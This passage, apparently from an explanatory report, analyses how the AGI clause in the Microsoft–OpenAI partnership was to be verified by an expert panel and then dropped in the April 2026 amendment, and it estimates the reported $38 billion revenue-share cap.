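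Any of these will do as a quick explanation for a general reader, but none describes what the panel would have had to decide. In October 2025 Reuters could not yet have quoted the 2019 contract, but it could have quoted the nearly identical wording in OpenAI's Charter.

It is also uncertain whether the panel would have used the 2019 wording. Edwards described the $100 billion profit test as something the companies had agreed on "previously", but the joint post does not mention it. The answer would have affected who belonged on the panel, because AI researchers and labour economists could judge whether a system outperforms people at most work, but forecasting $100 billion of profit is a job for accountants.

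### Objections to the panel

The companies described the panel in one sentence of the joint post. Edwards noted that they had not said who would serve on it, how they would choose the members or what criteria the members would apply. OpenAI declined to give Field more details. The companies also did not say how many members would have to agree, what access the panel would have to unreleased models, or whether the losing side could appeal.

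The choice of panel members mattered most, because the two companies wanted opposite verdicts. If the panel confirmed OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, and Microsoft would also lose its exclusivity. Experts who expect AGI soon and experts who think current methods will never reach it could disagree in good faith about the same system, so whoever chose the members could strongly influence the verdict.

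The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected more broadly to the deal's reliance on AGI. In February 2025 Nadella had called claims of an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had written in March that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and in August Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". Yet the contract required a single date on which AGI began. On the October livestream Altman preferred to discuss a different goal, building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It is hard to see how a panel would have classified such a system, since research is only one kind of paid work.

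The Decoder also wrote that there was no clear definition of AGI and that the companies themselves were "making the call". Its second article, *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, added that Altman and Nadella had shown in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. These criticisms go a little too far. In February 2026 the companies referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" and to a set process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, so the contract contained both, although the companies had not published them. The public could not check whether the panel was independent, but that does not show that it lacked independence.

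### Why a panel was still an improvement

Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could declare AGI alone, and OpenAI stood to gain from doing so. Field criticized the deal but thought a panel made sense for this reason, especially because an announcement of AGI could move financial markets. Executives can also use the term loosely. According to the Reuters commentary, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. There is no sign that OpenAI treated the remark as a declaration under the contract.

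The same commentary compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster. Early bonds also had vague terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane took five years in court. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a given place. Similarly, drug companies that buy smaller rivals often make part of the price depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

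The panel resembles the drug example more than the wind gauge. No instrument measures AGI, but an outside body can still give a ruling that both sides have agreed to accept. The deal fell short of the drug example, though, because the drug regulator exists independently of any merger and publishes its standards. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* described the panel as a welcome outside check, which is fair. It also suggested that the deal had made AGI a formal, technical milestone, but the joint post doesn't support this because it contains no definition of AGI.

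Less would also have depended on the panel's decision than had depended on the OpenAI board's before. Microsoft's rights to models and products were fixed through 2032, so a wrong verdict could no longer cut it off from the technology its products ran on. A wrong verdict would mainly have moved money between two large companies, which could have argued about that in court without putting customers at risk. For shareholders, the fixed rights were probably a bigger improvement than the panel.

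### Did the companies ever name a panel?

Microsoft and OpenAI have apparently not publicly named the panel's members. On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure its investors and customers. The companies wrote that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but they didn't describe the process or say who would sit on the panel. They may have chosen people privately, or agreed only on how to choose them if OpenAI ever claimed to have reached AGI. The second approach would have been normal for a commercial contract, in which the parties often appoint an arbitrator only once they have a dispute.

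There is also no public record of OpenAI submitting a claim. On April 27, 2026, just under six months after announcing the panel, the companies made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress. Microsoft's announcement of the change does not mention a panel.

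## How the AGI condition was dropped in 2026

On February 27, 2026, two months before they removed the AGI condition, Microsoft and OpenAI assured investors that it had not changed. OpenAI had just announced a $110 billion funding round that included Amazon, whose cloud service competes with Azure. According to BTW Media, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

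Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would also become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents. In their joint statement, which OpenAI (2026) published the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that arrangements like this "were always contemplated under our agreements". Microsoft would keep its exclusive licence and receive a share of what OpenAI earned through other clouds.

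### The dispute over Amazon's cloud

The companies also wrote that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs. In a stateless call, a developer's program sends the model everything it needs in one request, and the service keeps nothing for the next one. An agent that works on a task for several days needs memory, so OpenAI and Amazon could argue that a platform for such agents fell outside Microsoft's exclusivity. But an agent still has to query a model at every step, and Microsoft could argue that each query was an ordinary API call. The companies did not settle this in public, writing only that Frontier would stay on Azure and that Azure would host any stateless calls resulting from the work with Amazon.

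Nineteen days later the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI. Reuters relayed the story on March 18 and said it could not immediately verify it. According to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026), Microsoft executives thought that selling Frontier through AWS would violate the spirit of their contract, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. The three companies were still trying to settle the matter before Frontier's launch.

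The Reuters story is misleading on two points. As BTW Media pointed out, the $50 billion in the headline was Amazon's investment in OpenAI, not the price of a cloud contract. Reuters also summarized the February statement as saying that Azure was the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's models, leaving out the word "stateless", which probably gave OpenAI and Amazon their best argument.

Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the arrangement but took no legal action.

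### A forecast of a fight over AGI

Around this time Reuters published the opinion piece *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, probably through Breakingviews. The Daily Star printed it under the byline "REUTERS, New York", with no writer's name or date. The piece must have appeared after February 27, because it mentions the $110 billion round, and almost certainly before April 27, because it treats the expert panel as still in place.

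The commentary argues that the secrecy of the contract and the sums at stake made it "almost inevitable" that a theoretical debate about AGI would become a contractual dispute. One reason is that nobody could easily tell whether the AGI condition had been met. A system might be able to do most paid work long before employers used it for that work, especially if legal or ethical concerns slowed them down, and its ability seems hard to prove without such use. The commentary also cites a 2023 paper in which Google researchers made a similar complaint about OpenAI's definition.

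The other reason is money. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and most of those payments would stop at AGI, just as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would have offset only about 27 cents of each dollar it lost, because that was its share of OpenAI's savings.

The forecast was wrong, at least as the commentary stated it. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI never submitted an AGI claim to the panel, and the companies dropped the condition within two months. Their dispute that spring was about Amazon. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which summarizes a report from The Information, OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS was the immediate reason for the new talks, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally.

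The commentary's reasoning holds up better than its prediction. It quotes Altman telling CNBC after the funding round that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer making deals that end when it arrives. OpenAI had evidently concluded that the condition caused problems in new contracts, and it already had an older contract to rewrite.

### The April 27 amendment

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the amended agreement by posting the same five bullet points. The table compares them with the October terms.

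| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Clouds OpenAI can sell on | API access mainly on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of Azure sales of OpenAI models, as The Information reported | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue until the panel verified AGI | Same rate through 2030, up to a cap |
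| Research IP | Until the panel verified AGI or after 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies any claim of AGI | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's non-exclusive licence lets it keep using OpenAI's models in its own products, but OpenAI can now also license them to Microsoft's competitors. This change and the freedom to sell on any cloud ended the argument over Frontier, because OpenAI no longer had to show that its agents were not an API. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the same day that OpenAI's models would reach AWS customers "in the coming weeks".

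Microsoft kept a head start. OpenAI has to release its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide what they need. The wording is odd because, read literally, it lets OpenAI go elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Foley took it to mean unable or unwilling, which makes more commercial sense, because otherwise Microsoft could hold up a product by declining to support it. The companies also did not say how long the head start lasts, and it would be worth very little if it were only a few hours.

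Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. If those sales came to $5 billion in a year, Microsoft would previously have paid OpenAI $1 billion at the reported 20% rate, and it would now keep that money. But it may sell less, since customers who had to use Azure can now buy the same models from Amazon.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The last of the five points, that Microsoft takes part in OpenAI's growth as a major shareholder, left the existing arrangement unchanged.

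### Why the clause is considered dead

The companies' April post did not mention AGI, and its phrase about technology progress strictly applies only to the revenue share. Willison still read the phrase as "a declaration that the AGI clause is now dead", with the caveat "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley and The Decoder agreed.

The rest of the amendment supports them, because it left almost nothing for a declaration of AGI to change. Microsoft lost its exclusivity whether or not OpenAI built AGI, and the revenue share no longer depended on AGI.

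Research IP, the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models, is the main exception, because the April post covers only "OpenAI IP for models and products". The companies may have ended Microsoft's access to research IP, fixed its end at 2030, or left the October wording unchanged. If they left it unchanged, the panel would still have to verify any claim of AGI, and a verified claim could end that access early. It is also unclear what happened to the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology, which were to last until OpenAI declared AGI.

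The best evidence that nothing of the clause survives came on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack passage quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Tech Trenches, a commentator's newsletter, gives his words as "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

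Brockman is a senior executive of one of the two parties, so his statement about the contract counts for more than outsiders' readings of a blog post. But he was answering offhand at a product launch and may not have had research IP in mind. He may also have overlooked Amazon's investment. The Reuters commentary relays a report by The Information that a large part of that investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. If the final contract included that condition, achieving AGI could still release billions of dollars to OpenAI, from Amazon rather than Microsoft.

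The disagreement over Astra also gives some idea of what the panel would have faced. Information Age reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", while Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Astra had nearly perfect scores on hard tests of mathematics and abstract puzzles. But the 2019 contract's criterion was economically valuable work, and Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of paid tasks in 44 occupations. Even a top score on GDPval would not have settled the question, because it tests single tasks, not whole jobs.

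Under the October terms, a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on how the panel resolved that disagreement. The fight the Reuters commentary predicted might well have started in September if the companies had kept the condition.

### How Reuters covered the amendment

Reuters' *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity* (2026) leads with Microsoft losing its sole access to OpenAI's technology and discusses Amazon before AGI. It gives only part of one sentence to the AGI condition, which Reuters had followed since 2024. Reuters wrote that OpenAI's payments were no longer tied to its technology milestones, "including if it achieves artificial general intelligence".

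Reuters interpreted the companies' phrase "technology progress" as a reference to AGI. The interpretation is sound, and it was useful to readers who would not have guessed what the phrase meant. But Reuters did not attribute it to a source or explain what had happened to the panel and research IP.

A summary above the copy on Virginia Business's website wrongly says that Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner through 2032. The companies gave that date only for the licence, as the article below the summary correctly states.

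Reuters was stronger on the commercial reasons for the deal. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Reuters that OpenAI needed the new terms to win business customers. Companies on Amazon's and Google's clouds had found its products hard to integrate, he said, and could now consider OpenAI alongside Anthropic. Barclays analysts thought Microsoft also benefited, because it would not have to build all of OpenAI's data centers. Reuters added that ending exclusivity might help Microsoft with competition regulators in Britain, the United States and Europe. Microsoft's shares fell 1.3% at first but were up 0.3% by midday, so investors apparently did not think it had lost much.

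### The $38 billion cap

OpenAI's payments are capped, but the companies did not say at what amount. On May 11 The Information put the cap at $38 billion, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters reported the figure the same day but said it could not immediately verify it (Palyekar, in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*). Reuters published the story outside business hours, and neither company had responded by then.

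At the reported rate of 20%, it is easy to work out how much revenue the cap covers:

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

Once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue that counts towards the cap, it owes Microsoft nothing more, even if that happens well before 2030. The forecasts behind Kwok's October estimate implied about $500 billion of revenue by 2030. If OpenAI met them, it would stop paying after earning 38% of that revenue and save $62 billion.

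It is not known which payments count towards the cap. Palyekar wrote of "total revenue-sharing payments", which could mean everything OpenAI has paid since the partnership began, or only what it has paid since the October deal or the April amendment. At a 20% rate, each $1 billion of past payments that counts towards the cap exempts $5 billion of future revenue from the share. If OpenAI had already paid $6 billion that counted, for example, it would owe a share on only another $160 billion of revenue.

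When the AGI condition was dropped, OpenAI also lost the chance to end its payments early by building AGI. Suppose the cap counts only payments made after the amendment. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have paid 20% of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. If that had happened after another $50 billion of revenue, it would have paid $10 billion. Under the April terms, it could owe up to $38 billion whether or not it builds AGI. The amendment saves OpenAI money only if its revenue would have exceeded $190 billion before the panel verified AGI.

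OpenAI could not count on the panel to agree that AGI had arrived, and it needed Microsoft's permission to sell through Amazon. This helps explain a trade that looks strange for a company whose president thought just over four months later that AGI had probably arrived. A fixed maximum is also easier to explain to investors, and according to The Information, the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to them ahead of a public offering.

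### The position at the end of 2026

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 30, 2026, states that the company holds about 25% of OpenAI, down from 27% in October 2025, because OpenAI has since raised money from other investors. At the $852 billion valuation that Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it’* (2026) reported in June, the stake is worth about $213 billion, up from $135 billion in October 2025.

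The filing also shows that Microsoft had paid only $11.9 billion of its $13.0 billion commitment by the end of June. Reporters often give the larger figure as the amount invested, as Reuters did in May when it described Microsoft's investment as "totaling $13 billion since 2019".

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI that year. The figure combines the revenue share with OpenAI's payments under other commercial arrangements, such as those for computing, so outsiders can't use it to check the 20% rate or work out how much of the cap OpenAI has used.

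Microsoft also still depends on OpenAI as a customer. Foley reported that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, or about $281 billion. The end of Microsoft's exclusive licence did not cancel those orders. OpenAI has used its new freedom to announce Astra for both Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on July 28 by the Pakistani site ProPakistani, is almost certainly a late report of the April deal, although it says the companies "revised their partnership again". It lists the same terms: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, sales on any cloud, capped payments through 2030 and no payments from Microsoft. It also reports a fall of more than 1% in Microsoft's shares, which matches Reuters' account of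 April 27.

The full text of the amended agreement may come out through OpenAI's public offering. On June 8 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the US securities regulator, which lets a company keep its draft prospectus private while officials review it. OpenAI had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while". In September, Information Age still described OpenAI as preparing for the offering. A company listing in the United States generally has to describe its most important contracts in the public prospectus and file copies of them. It can black out some commercially sensitive terms, which might include the cap.
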